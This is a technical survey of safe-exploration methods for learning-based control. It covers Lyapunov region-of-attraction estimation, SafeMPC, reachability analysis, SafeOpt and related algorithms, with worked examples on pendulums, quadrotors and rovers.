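A controller that balances a pendulum has a region of attraction, which is the set of states from which it brings the pendulum back upright. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) estimate this region from experiments that never leave it.

A safe set can be defined using a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. A level set contains all states with V(x) ≤ c for some constant c. If V decreases along every trajectory in a level set, no trajectory can leave the set, because V would have to rise above c, and all of them converge to the equilibrium.

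The engineer must supply both V and the controller π, and V must already decrease in a small region around the equilibrium, which serves as the safe seed. Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume that g has a bounded RKHS norm, that the prior model has the equilibrium in the right place, and that the controller can measure the state's rate of change with bounded noise. Their algorithm then repeats five steps:

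1. Fit a GP to g as it acts under the controller π.
2. Convert the interval for g into an interval for V̇, the rate at which V changes. In one dimension V̇(x) = V′(x)(h(x) + g(x)), so V̇ has mean V′(x)(h(x) + μ(x)) and standard deviation |V′(x)|σ(x).
3. On a grid of states with spacing τ, check that the upper end of the interval for V̇ is below −Lτ, where L is a Lipschitz constant of V̇.
4. Find the largest c for which every grid state in the level set passes, and take that level set together with the seed as the safe set.
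5. Measure g at the most uncertain state in the safe set.

The margin Lτ covers the states between grid points. Every state is within τ/2 of a grid point, so half the margin would be enough. Near the equilibrium, V can hardly fall, so no grid state there could pass the check. In practice, the check therefore has to leave out the seed.

In one dimension, let ẋ = −x + g(x) and V(x) = x², so V̇ = 2x(−x + g(x)). If the interval for g at x = 1 runs from −0.4 to 0.6, V̇ lies between −2.8 and −0.8, and V decreases for every g in that interval. If the interval at x = 1.5 runs from −0.2 to 1.8, V̇ lies between −5.1 and 0.9. The best estimate of V̇ there is −2.1, but V could plausibly increase, so the level set must stop short of x = 1.5. It must also stop short of x = −1.5, however narrow the interval for g is there, because V has the same value at both states.

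The method is conservative mainly because the engineer fixes the shape of the level sets at the start, so a single uncertain state stops the set from growing in any direction.

Berkenkamp and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from angles beyond 30°. The prior model was linear, ignored friction and made the pendulum 50 grams too light. The region of attraction computed from this model alone included unsafe states. After 100 measurements, the algorithm's level set lay inside the true region. They attribute the gap between the two to the grid margin. As in the rover experiment, the confidence multiplier (here 2) was far below the theorem's, so the simulation does not test the guarantee.

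### Whether the system can get to the chosen state

Step 5 may pick any state in the level set. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, so the pendulum cannot stop at a chosen state and wait for a measurement. π cannot move it outwards either, because V always decreases under π. To reach an outer state, the controller has to apply other inputs, but the GP in step 1 describes only what happens under π.

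Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that some control method can drive the system to any chosen state without leaving the set. They point out that any method that switches to π at the boundary stays inside. But such a method may keep turning back at the boundary and never reach the chosen state. They acknowledge that a practical version would have to choose only among states the system can safely reach. A Lyapunov level set therefore guarantees that the system can return safely from any state in it, but not that the system can reach that state.

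### Plans that end in a terminal safe set

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduces SafeMPC, which certifies whole trajectories instead. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. SafeMPC lets the system leave a known safe region only while it has a plan that brings it back within T steps for every plausible g.

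The known region, called the terminal safe set, has a backup controller that can keep the system there indefinitely. For a car, the set might be slow driving near the middle of the lane. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a set and controller are hard to find for general systems. They also assume a smooth prior model and a bounded RKHS norm for g.

The controller cannot predict a single future state, so it predicts an ellipsoid that contains all the plausible ones. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, it carries out the following steps:

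1. Approximate h by a linear function around the centre of the current ellipsoid, move the ellipsoid accordingly, and shift it by the GP's mean for g.
2. Bound the error in this approximation. The bound adds up the GP's uncertainty at the centre, bσ, the curvature of h across the ellipsoid, and the most that g can change between the centre and the edge.
3. Enclose the moved ellipsoid and the error together in a new ellipsoid.

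Repeating this T times gives a chain of ellipsoids. A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last lies inside the terminal set. The same unknown g acts at every step, so a model that underestimates it once is likely to do so again. The interval for g holds at all states and inputs at once, so Koller and colleagues do not need to assume that successive errors are independent.

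The ellipsoids can grow quickly. For example, suppose a position x moves to x + a + g(x) at each step, where bσ = 0.1 everywhere and g changes by at most 0.3 per unit of distance. If the controller fixes its inputs in advance, each step turns a range of possible positions with half-width r into one with half-width 1.3r + 0.1. From a known starting position, the half-widths after one to four steps are 0.10, 0.23, 0.40 and 0.62. If the terminal set runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the controller can certify a return of three steps but not four. If more data halved bσ, it could certify a return of five steps.

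SafeMPC reduces this growth by planning feedback as well as inputs. If the feedback in the example corrects half of any deviation, each step changes the half-width from r to 0.8r + 0.1. The half-width rises to 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30 over the first four steps and stays below 0.5, so uncertainty no longer limits the length of the return.

The enclosures restrict the plan further when the state has more than one dimension. In two dimensions, the errors in step 2 form a rectangle, and the ellipse that SafeMPC uses to enclose it has 57 per cent more area. The extra area contains states that are impossible under the model, but the plan must ensure that they are safe too.

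If the planner fails to find a new plan at the next step, the system follows the rest of the old plan, which ends in the terminal set, and then switches to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues prove that, with this fallback, a system starting in the terminal set satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. In normal operation, SafeMPC also avoids unreachable targets, because every state it plans to measure lies on a trajectory from the current state. In one of their pendulum experiments, they drop this requirement and reset the pendulum to any chosen state before each measurement.

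### Reachability against worst-case disturbances

Both of these methods need the engineer to supply a controller that is safe somewhere. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) computes the safe controller and the safe set together. It assumes that the effect of the inputs is known and that the unknown part of the dynamics is a disturbance d(x) that depends only on the state.

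Akametalu and colleagues compute the safe set by treating the disturbance as an opponent in a game. At each state, the opponent may choose any disturbance within a bound, and the controller tries to keep the system inside the constraints. The safe set contains the states from which the controller can always do so. To find it, they solve a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, a differential equation for such games, on a grid. For each state, the solution gives a safety value, which is roughly how far from the constraint boundary the controller can guarantee to keep the system, and the input that achieves it. States with a non-negative value are safe. A learning algorithm may apply any input while the system is inside the set, but the safe input takes over at the edge.

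Learning the disturbance enlarges the safe set, as the example of a falling drone shows. Suppose its rotors can slow its fall at 4 metres per second squared in still air, and a downdraught may reduce that deceleration by up to 2. If the drone is falling at 2 metres per second, it needs 1 metre to stop. If the data indicate that the downdraught reduces the deceleration by at most 0.5, the drone needs only 0.57 metres and may fly lower. If the data are misleading and the true reduction is 2, a drone that starts braking 0.57 metres above the floor hits it at 1.3 metres per second.

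For a given bound on the disturbance, this method finds the largest safe set and is not restricted to level sets or a planning horizon. It is still conservative because the opponent can jump between extreme disturbances at neighbouring states, while a real disturbance usually varies smoothly. The grid also limits the method to small systems, since with 50 points per variable, three variables need 125,000 grid points and six need about 16 billion. Cao and Coogan, in *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability*, instead enclose the reachable states in multidimensional boxes, which can be computed efficiently and tightened as measurements arrive.

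Akametalu and colleagues bound the disturbance by the GP's mean plus or minus two or three standard deviations. The true disturbance can fall outside this interval, so they check the bound during operation. When a measured disturbance comes too close to the edge of the interval, the controller shrinks the safe set to the states whose safety value is at least that of the current state. This works even if the GP is wrong in many places, as long as the interval contains the true disturbance along the edge of one level set between the original boundary and the current state. The safe input can then stop the system from crossing that edge.

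They tested the check on the vertical flight of a real quadrotor. After a first flight with a wide bound, the GP gave a safe set that was too large. Five seconds into the second flight, the controller detected the discrepancy and shrank the set. It shrank the set several more times, and the flight ended safely. The GP fitted afterwards gave a set between the first two in size. In another test, the initial bound was ten times tighter and failed to contain the true disturbance. The quadrotor hit the ground twice without the check, but with it, the quadrotor retreated to the state with the highest safety value until the controller had a better model.

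This method has no exploration targets. The task or the learning algorithm determines where the system goes, and the GP learns from whatever data result. In the tests, the quadrotor followed an altitude path that the experimenters had chosen in advance.

### The equilibrium between a feasible zone and a model

None of these three constructions shows how large the safe set could become through exploration. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) make this the main question of *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They describe the model and the safe set as determining each other, and look for the point at which neither can improve.

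In their framework, an uncertain model lists every next state that could follow each pair of state and input. A feasible zone is a set of such pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every listed next state also belongs to the zone, with at least one permitted input. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* treats slips in the same way, but here the alternatives reflect ignorance of the dynamics, so data can remove them. Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) works as follows:

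1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Measure every pair in the zone, so that only the true next state is left for each.
3. Outside the zone, delete every next state that is incompatible with the measurements and an assumed Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics.
4. Repeat until neither the zone nor the model changes.

Step 3 can enlarge the zone by ruling out positions that an unmeasured pair could lead to. Suppose a measured pair leads to position 3, an unmeasured pair at distance 1 from it could lead to any whole-number position from 1 to 7, and positions from 5 upwards are unsafe. If L = 1.5, the unmeasured pair must lead to a position within 1.5 of position 3. Only 2, 3 and 4 remain possible, so the pair may join the zone. If L = 3, only position 7 is ruled out, and the pair stays outside because it could still lead to 5 or 6.

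Doing step 3 exactly means checking whether each possible next state belongs to some complete Lipschitz function. Yang and colleagues show that this amounts to a well-known NP-hard problem. Their practical version compares pairs two at a time and deletes a next state if some other pair has no possible next state close enough to it. If L is large enough, this never deletes the true next state, but it may leave impossible ones in the model, which can make the zone too small.

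The tests of this version used a double integrator (a point moving along a line, where the input sets its acceleration), a pendulum, and a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle. The last column of the table gives the explored zone as a share of the largest zone under the true dynamics.

| Task and setting | Iterations | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, L = 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
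| Double integrator, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator, no region with known dynamics | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, L = 3 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, L = 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle, L = 3 | 10 | 95.78% |

The collapse between 1.90 and 2.00 probably comes from the coarse grid. For pairs at distance 1, a constant of 2.00 allows next states two squares apart, while 1.90 rules them out. The true constant for the double integrator is 1.73, so overestimating it by 16 per cent stopped exploration almost at once.

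Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a large L and lowering it until the result is reasonable, but never below the true value. However, the zone keeps growing when L falls below the true value, so its growth doesn't show that L is too low. Data can show this only if the system has measured two pairs that violate L. Yang and colleagues also suggest estimating L from existing data by a statistical method, but this doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound.

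The experiments had no constraint violations. This is weak evidence of safety on a real machine, because the initial model listed all states in a ball around each true next state as possible outcomes, so it was guaranteed to include the true one. SEE also assumes that dynamics are deterministic and that an experiment can start in any state, which is a stronger assumption than the Lyapunov method makes. But an experiment cannot stop just before a violation once it has started, so the system still needs inputs that keep it safe indefinitely.

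### Learning random dynamics from repeated trials

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, drop both the prior model and the assumption of deterministic motion. They consider systems, such as a drone in turbulence, that move continuously under random forces. Their algorithm chooses a control law from a family with parameters θ, rather than a state to visit, and runs it from the usual starting conditions. Because it can always start from these conditions, it doesn't need to reach a particular state before measuring.

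The price is that the system has to get back to its starting conditions after every run. The algorithm therefore estimates two probabilities for each θ and time t: the probability that the system is in the safe region, and the probability that it is in a region from which the operator can reset it. At the outset, it needs at least one control law and duration that meet both requirements. It also assumes that the probability density of the state varies smoothly with θ, time and position. Each round has four steps:

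1. Run the chosen control law Q times, and estimate the density of the state at the chosen time.
2. From the density, calculate the probabilities of being safe and of being resettable.
3. Use kernel regression, which has the same form as the GP formulas, to extend these estimates to other control laws and times, with lower confidence bounds.
4. Among the runs whose lower bounds show that they stay safe throughout and end in the reset region, choose the control law and time with the largest uncertainty.

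The algorithm stops when the largest uncertainty falls below a tolerance η. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every chosen run meets the two requirements, and that the errors in the estimated densities and probabilities are at most proportional to η within the certified set. For sufficiently smooth systems, they show that the number of rounds N is at most a multiple of η⁻³, provided that Q grows like N³. The resulting bound on the total number of runs is of order η⁻¹², so halving η multiplies the bound by about 4,096.

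Their safety requirement limits the probability of being unsafe at each moment separately, which is weaker than limiting the probability of being unsafe at any time during the run. Suppose gusts blow a drone out of bounds for one second of every ten-second flight, and that second is equally likely to be any of the ten. The drone is safe with probability 0.9 at each moment, which satisfies a 10 per cent limit, even though it leaves the safe region on every flight.

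In simulations, a point moved around a square with a patch of strong noise and had to finish in a disc around its starting position. After 1,000 rounds, Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared the predicted safety probabilities with simulated ones for randomly selected control laws. The mean squared error was 0.70 with a 10 per cent limit on each kind of failure, 0.37 with a 50 per cent limit, and 0.002 with no limit. Predicting 0.5 for every control law would have given an error of at most 0.25. The likely reason for the large errors is that the regression's predictions fall towards zero where it has no data, so it treats unexplored control laws as unsafe. The errors don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the certified set, but they show that the model learned little about other control laws under strict limits.

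### How far the safe set is guaranteed to grow

Only the Lyapunov method and SEE come with a result about how far the safe set grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove the Lyapunov result for a variant of their algorithm that uses the Lipschitz constant of V̇ to extend the safe set. They compare it with an ideal explorer that knows V̇ to within ε throughout its current level set. This explorer uses the Lipschitz constant to certify nearby grid states, moves to the largest level set that fits inside the certified states, and repeats until it can add no more states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm certifies at least as much as this explorer after finitely many measurements, and never more than an explorer with exact knowledge could.

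The upper bound on the number of measurements rises with the number of grid states in that largest set. A finer grid reduces the required safety margin but weakens this bound on exploration time. The theorem also assumes the system can reach every state the algorithm picks. Even then, the final set may be much smaller than the region of attraction if the level sets of V don't match the region's shape well.

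SEE does not depend on a Lyapunov function. Yang and colleagues prove that its zone never shrinks and that it reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds when there are finitely many states and inputs. The equilibrium zone can still be smaller than the largest zone under the true dynamics, because some states may remain impossible to certify from inside. The pendulum's 52 per cent could be due to this limit or to the approximation in step 3, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

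Koller and colleagues guarantee safety but don't guarantee that the safe set grows. Their terminal set stays fixed, whereas the home set of Prajapat and colleagues could expand. A system that starts in the terminal set and runs without resets always stays within T − 1 steps of it, even with a perfect model. Koller and colleagues suggest that stability regions like those from the Lyapunov method could be adapted to serve as terminal sets. Such a set could grow as the model improves, but their theorem doesn't cover a terminal set that changes.

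In the reachability method, the safe set may grow or shrink whenever the GP changes, as it did in the quadrotor tests. Akametalu and colleagues take those tests as a sign that the computed set approaches the true safe set as data accumulate, but they do not prove this. The method also does not direct the system towards data that would enlarge the set.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues guarantee that exploration ends, but leave analysis of the final set's size to future work. They observe that control laws close to the safety or reset limit need especially accurate estimates, which slows exploration there and may stop it. If such control laws surround the initial one, the algorithm may never reach safe control laws beyond them.

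## Choosing the most uncertain safe state

The controller must choose which state in the safe set to measure. The simplest rule is to choose the state where the model's uncertainty is highest. Some later algorithms restrict this rule to states whose measurement could enlarge the safe set. Others accept any state with high enough uncertainty, so that a vehicle need not cross the whole safe region for every measurement.

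### Uncertainty sampling

In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter and colleagues (2015) apply the simple rule to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the data it learns from. They use a GP classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions and explore by maximizing differential entropy, which for a normal distribution means choosing the safe state with the largest predictive standard deviation σₙ(x). They derive an upper bound on the probability of failure and test the method on a controller that has to hold up an inverted pendulum.

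In the one-dimensional example, a reading of 2 at x = 0 certified the states from about −0.82 to 0.82. The standard deviation grows with distance from 0, so uncertainty sampling picks an edge of this interval. Suppose the controller measures just inside the right edge, at x = 0.8, where the model predicts 1.44 and the lower bound is 0.06. If the reading is 1.4, the safe set expands to about −0.91 to 1.32.

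The table compares choosing the most uncertain safe state with two alternatives. Each reading is close to the model's prediction, so the differences come mainly from where the controller measures.

| Second measurement | Interval width beforehand | Information gained | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, reading 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 nats | −0.83 to 0.83 |
| x = 0.24, reading 1.92 | 1.02 | 1.01 nats | −0.95 to 1.06 |
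| x = 0.8, reading 1.4 | 2.77 | 1.94 nats | −0.91 to 1.32 |

Measuring again at the centre achieves almost nothing, however often it is repeated. Even if q(0) were known to be exactly 2, the safe set would still end at ±0.83, because how much q decreases away from the centre would remain uncertain.

If the controller had measured 0.5 instead of 1.4 at x = 0.8, the right-hand edge would have moved only to 0.93. The left-hand edge would have moved further, to −1.09, because the model's estimate of q would fall more slowly on that side.

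After the reading of 1.4, the standard deviation is 0.67 at the left-hand edge and 0.39 at the right-hand edge. The next target is therefore −0.91, and the controller has to go back across the region it has already explored. This doesn't matter if x is a controller gain, but if x is a rover's position, the rover has to drive a long way.

### Expanders and possible maximisers

Uncertainty sampling also does not account for whether a measurement could help certify new states as safe. Suppose a rover's safe region is a square 20 length scales on each side. It contains 400 square patches one length scale across, and 76 of these touch the border. Measurements in the other 324 reveal little about the ground outside, but uncertainty sampling keeps choosing them until their variance is low too.

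Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) address this in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, works on a finite set of states. For each state x in the current safe set Sₙ, it computes

eₙ(x) = the number of states x′ outside Sₙ for which uₙ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the distance between the two states. A state is an expander if eₙ(x) is at least 1. The upper bound uₙ(x) is the best value that q could plausibly have at x. If even this value would not certify any new state, measuring at x cannot enlarge the safe set by the Lipschitz step.

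The rule lets the controller drop an edge that it has already explored well. Suppose the interval at an edge state runs from 0.02 to 0.15, the nearest state outside the safe set is 0.1 away, and L is 2. Certifying that neighbour as safe would require a value of at least 0.2 at the edge state. The interval's upper end is only 0.15, so the edge state is not an expander.

SafeOpt has to find the state with the highest value as well as enlarge the safe set. In its original form, the function it maximises is also the safety function. For example, doctors may look for the electrical stimulus that produces the best response in a patient without letting the response fall below a minimum. To find the best state, SafeOpt keeps a separate set of possible maximisers, which contains every safe state whose upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound in Sₙ. If the intervals are correct, a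 state outside this set cannot be the best safe state.

Each round, SafeOpt measures the state with the widest confidence interval among the expanders and the possible maximisers. An engineer can stop it when this width falls to ε. SafeOpt then returns the state with the highest lower bound. With high probability, that state's value is within ε of the best value that any algorithm could safely reach while knowing the function only to within ε.

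In the one-dimensional example, every safe state is a possible maximiser after the first reading. The second reading, 1.4 at x = 0.8, extends the safe set to 1.32 but also rules out every state beyond about 0.66 as a maximiser. Their upper bounds are all below the largest lower bound, which is 1.78, near the centre. From then on, SafeOpt measures near the right-hand edge only if doing so might expand the safe set further.

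Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that ignores expanders and always measures the safe state with the highest upper bound. They used 100 random functions, each on a 50 by 50 grid, with 100 different safe seeds per function and 100 measurements per run. The simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes got stuck at a local maximum. To reach a higher peak, it would have had to measure edge states with values just above the threshold, but these never had the highest upper bound. The functions were drawn from the same GP that the algorithms used as their model, so the comparison shows the benefit of expanders under ideal conditions.

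### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt compares interval widths to decide between expansion and optimisation. This comparison makes less sense when safety and performance are different quantities, such as a temperature and a gripping force, because their uncertainties have no common scale.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) separate the two tasks in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first measures only expanders, always choosing the one with the widest interval for any of the safety functions. When this stage ends, StageOpt searches for the best safe state with an ordinary optimisation rule, such as measuring where the upper bound on performance is highest.

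In simulations, the safety functions varied a tenth as much as the performance function. The first stage ended when the safe set had stopped growing for 10 measurements, or after 80 measurements at most. StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found a good state sooner. The two methods differed little in the simplest test, which had a single safety function. Separating the two stages can waste measurements, because the first stage explores in every direction even if the best state is close to the seed.

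A clinical study used a version of StageOpt that learns from comparisons between treatments. To improve a tetraplegic patient's grip, the algorithm chose stimulation patterns for an implanted 32-channel electrode over 10 weeks and 564 trials. It tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations, and its patterns outperformed the physicians' best choice after about 400. The study involved only one patient, and Sui and colleagues assumed that the patient's response to stimulation did not change over the 10 weeks.

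### Tuning a quadrotor without a Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt uses L to certify states and to identify expanders, but engineers rarely know its value. The GP's lower bounds can certify states without it, which amounts to setting L to infinity. This doesn't work for identifying expanders, because with an infinite L no state could certify another. In the rover experiment, Turchetta and colleagues therefore kept a finite L for the expanders only.

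Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) remove L from both tasks in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. To decide whether a safe state x is an expander, their version of SafeOpt carries out an imaginary measurement:

1. Add an artificial, noise-free reading equal to uₙ(x) at x.
2. Recompute the GP's lower bounds with this extra reading.
3. Count x as an expander if the lower bound at any state outside the safe set is now non-negative.

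Recomputing the GP for every safe state would be slow, so the algorithm considers only the states whose intervals are wider than that of every possible maximiser. It starts with the widest and stops as soon as it finds an expander, because no later candidate could have a wider interval.

This method was used to tune a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. Each exploration target was a setting of two controller gains, one for horizontal position error and one for velocity. The gains determined how far the quadrotor should tilt. The algorithm chose from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. It started from one combination that was stable but performed poorly.

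On each flight, the quadrotor had to move one metre. Its score over the next five seconds depended on position error, speed, tilt and control effort. A controller setting counted as safe if its score was above a minimum based on the initial controller's cost. This definition of safety is indirect because it relies on unstable controllers scoring much worse than stable ones, which is likely if the flight is long enough for the instability to show.

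With a confidence multiplier of 2, the quadrotor made 30 flights and none scored below the minimum. The algorithm first tried a few settings close to the initial gains, then sampled the safe region more coarsely to expand it, and finally concentrated on the best gains, which gave a fast and smooth response. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and that this setting makes the quadrotor unstable.

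The experiment was an early demonstration that the rule can work on a real machine. It is limited evidence of safety, because 30 flights without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of almost 10 per cent. Choosing targets was also easier than in the rover problem, because the experiment involved no travel between them.

Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) validated a method for safe active learning on a real-world engine example in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*. The method computes safety bounds faster, which matters because these bounds need many samples from the GP when the required probability of safety is high. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a real robot arm relied on a pessimistic safe set as it pushed between crisp cans, but its task was to reach a goal, so the experiment does not test whether measuring the most uncertain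 state is a good choice.

### Accepting any state that is uncertain enough

For a vehicle, the most uncertain safe state may be a poor target because it is far away. Prajapat and colleagues show that the guarantee of finite exploration doesn't require it. Their sampling rule accepts any state x in the pessimistic safe set for which

uₙ(x) − lₙ(x) ≥ ε.

For a system with dynamics, x must also belong to the reachable returnable set. When no such state is left, exploration ends.

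Take ε = 1 in the one-dimensional example. After the first reading, the rule accepts any state between about 0.23 and 0.82 on either side of 0. A vehicle at 0 could drive to 0.24 instead of 0.8, less than a third of the distance. The table shows that measuring there would still expand the safe set by about 63 per cent as much. The advantage is greater after the measurement at 0.8. Uncertainty sampling sends the vehicle 1.71 units back to the left-hand edge, while the ε-threshold rule accepts a state at 1.13, 0.33 units further on.

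A large ε makes exploration shorter but less complete. With a small ε, the rule accepts targets that provide barely enough information to justify travelling to them. But the rule only has to exclude uninformative targets, so the controller can choose among the rest by distance or by their usefulness for a task.

### Why exploration has to end

Prajapat and colleagues show that the rule cannot go on finding uncertain states forever, because each measurement at such a state provides at least a certain amount of information, and the information capacity limits the total.

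Suppose the controller has made N measurements under the rule. Let wᵢ be the width of the interval at the i-th target just before the measurement, σᵢ the standard deviation there, and bᵢ the confidence multiplier. As before, τ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the prior variance is at most 1.

1. The rule accepts only targets with wᵢ ≥ ε, so the squared widths add up to at least Nε²:

 Nε² ≤ Σ wᵢ².

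2. The interval extends at most bᵢσᵢ on either side of the mean, so wᵢ ≤ 2bᵢσᵢ. The multiplier never decreases, so we can replace every bᵢ with the last one:

 Σ wᵢ² ≤ 4b_N² Σ σᵢ².

3. Each variance is at most a multiple of a logarithm:

 σᵢ² ≤ ln(1 + σᵢ²/τ²) / ln(1 + 1/τ²).

The two sides are equal when σᵢ² is 0 and when it is 1. In between, the right-hand side is larger because the logarithm is concave.

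4. The information from all N measurements is I(y; q) = ½ Σ ln(1 + σᵢ²/τ²), so the logarithms add up to 2I(y; q). Putting this into the previous two lines gives

 Σ wᵢ² ≤ C·b_N²·I(y; q), where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/τ²).

5. By definition, I(y; q) is at most the information capacity γ_N. Therefore

 Nε² ≤ C·b_N²·γ_N.

The left-hand side grows in proportion to N. If b_N²γ_N grows more slowly than N, the inequality must eventually fail, and the largest N that satisfies it is the limit on the number of measurements. Prajapat and colleagues call this limit n*.

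The condition on b_N²γ_N is restrictive. The theoretical multiplier b_N grows roughly like the square root of γ_N, so b_N²γ_N grows roughly like γ_N². For the squared-exponential kernel, γ_N² grows only like a power of ln N. For the rover's Matérn kernel, the capacity bound from Srinivas and colleagues grows like N^0.55, and its square grows faster than N. The argument then requires a sharper capacity bound or a smoother kernel.

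The derivation does not require the target to be the most uncertain state, so it covers every rule that avoids intervals narrower than ε, including uncertainty sampling with a suitable stopping condition. SafeOpt's theorem gives a weaker bound, in which C is multiplied by one more than the number of safely reachable states, because its proof treats the periods between expansions separately and there may be as many expansions as states. On a map of 8,400 squares, this factor could be in the thousands, and a finer grid would increase it. Prajapat and colleagues add up the widths over the whole run, so their bound does not depend on a grid.

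The bound shows that exploration ends, but exploration could still end too early. Suppose a route leaves the set of states that the controller can safely reach and return from, and the upper bound is at least ε everywhere along it. Under the controllability assumption described earlier, the route must cross the edge of the pessimistic safe set, where the lower bound is zero. The interval at the crossing point is then at least ε wide, so the rule would accept that point as a target, and exploration cannot end while such a route exists.

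This proof uses only the intervals at the edge, so measuring there is enough for full exploration. Prajapat and colleagues therefore define expanders differently, as the reachable and returnable states that the controller can certify only by using a Lipschitz constant. In the one-dimensional example with L = 2, these are the states between about 0.82 and 0.95 on either side after the first reading. Restricting the targets to these states does not change the limit n*.

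### What the bound leaves out

The bound can be far larger than the number of measurements a controller needs. Suppose the safe seed contains ten states so far apart that a measurement at one reveals nothing about the others. The noise has standard deviation 0.1, the multiplier stays at 2, and ε is 0.4. One measurement narrows the interval at a state to 0.398, so the controller finishes after exactly ten measurements. The capacity is 5 ln(1 + 10N), and the bound is about 2,160 measurements.

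Most of the excess comes from line 3, which is very loose when the noise is small. We can avoid line 3 because each accepted target has a standard deviation of at least ε/(2b), and so provides at least ½ ln(1 + ε²/(4b²τ²)) nats. In the example this is 0.35 nats. Dividing the capacity by 0.35 gives a limit of about 100 measurements, which is still ten times too many.

A multiplier of 2 does not give the theorem's guarantee. With Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier, rescaled as before, and with B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the controller would need roughly 300 measurements, while the bound would exceed 150,000. An engineer can therefore use the theorem to show that exploration ends, but not to estimate how long it will take.

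The bound also counts a measurement next to the vehicle the same as one on the far side of the safe region. Prajapat and colleagues convert the bound to time by allotting T + T_c to each round, where T is the horizon for a trip and T_c is the longest time the vehicle may need to move between two home states. If each round takes up to a minute, the ten measurements in the illustration take at most ten minutes, but the bound is 36 hours. The conversion uses the longest possible time for every trip, so choosing nearby targets does not lower the bound.

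Computing time is also missing. The time needed to fit a GP exactly grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and choosing each target for a car requires solving a trajectory-planning problem. Either computation may be too slow for a physical machine that must make decisions in real time.

### Whether variance is the right thing to reduce

Bottero and colleagues object that uncertainty about the constraint is "only a proxy objective". The goal is to learn whether unvisited states are safe, and a large variance at a safe state doesn't show that measuring there would help.

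This matters less while the safe set is small and growing, because its most uncertain states are then usually on the edge, as in the one-dimensional example, and uncertainty sampling measures there without expanders. Once the controller has measured the edge well but the interior is still uncertain, it spends measurements deep inside the safe set, which full exploration doesn't need, as the proof above shows. SafeMDP's rover explored far less of Mars without expanders than with them.

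Measurements in the interior of the safe set are wasted only if the aim is to enlarge the set. In active learning, the aim may instead be an accurate model of the whole safe region, which is close to reducing the variance everywhere.

Restricting the choice to expanders corrects for the waste, but which states count as expanders depends on L. In the one-dimensional example after the first reading, with the safe set based on the GP's intervals, every safe state is an expander when L = 2. L = 3 excludes only the states within 0.08 of the centre, while L = 10 excludes all those within 0.55. If L is too small, the rule is the same as uncertainty sampling. If L is too large, a grid can have no expanders, and exploration ends early even though the GP could have certified more states.

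The imaginary measurement of Berkenkamp and colleagues avoids this choice, but states pass its test easily. In the example, even the centre counts as an expander, because a reading at the upper bound of 2.18 would move the edges from 0.82 to 0.88. A state passes if expansion is possible, regardless of how likely the favourable reading is or how many states it would certify. The controller then uses the interval width to choose among the states that pass.

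Width can be misleading when some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose one expander has a variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, and another has a variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.01. The rule chooses the first, although a measurement there provides 0.11 nats about q, compared with 1.97 nats at the second.

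## Choosing the measurement that tells most about safety

A controller can choose the measurement with the largest information gain instead of the one with the widest interval, but its designer must first decide what the information should be about.

### What the information is about

The simplest choice is the value of q at the measured state. A measurement at x then gives ½ ln(1 + σₙ²(x)/τ²) nats of information. If the noise is the same everywhere, this amount increases with the variance σₙ²(x), so the controller measures where uncertainty sampling would.

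With equal noise at every state, maximising information about the whole function q is the same as uncertainty sampling. A reading at x depends on q only through q(x), so once q(x) is known, the reading adds no information about q elsewhere. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with equal noise, the two methods are the same whenever the states of interest include every state the controller may measure.

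The two rules can differ when the noise varies from state to state, or when the controller wants to know about states it may not measure. Suppose it wants to know q(z) at some state z. A measurement at x removes a fraction r² of the variance at z, where

r² = ρₙ²(x, z) · σₙ²(x) / (σₙ²(x) + τ²(x)).

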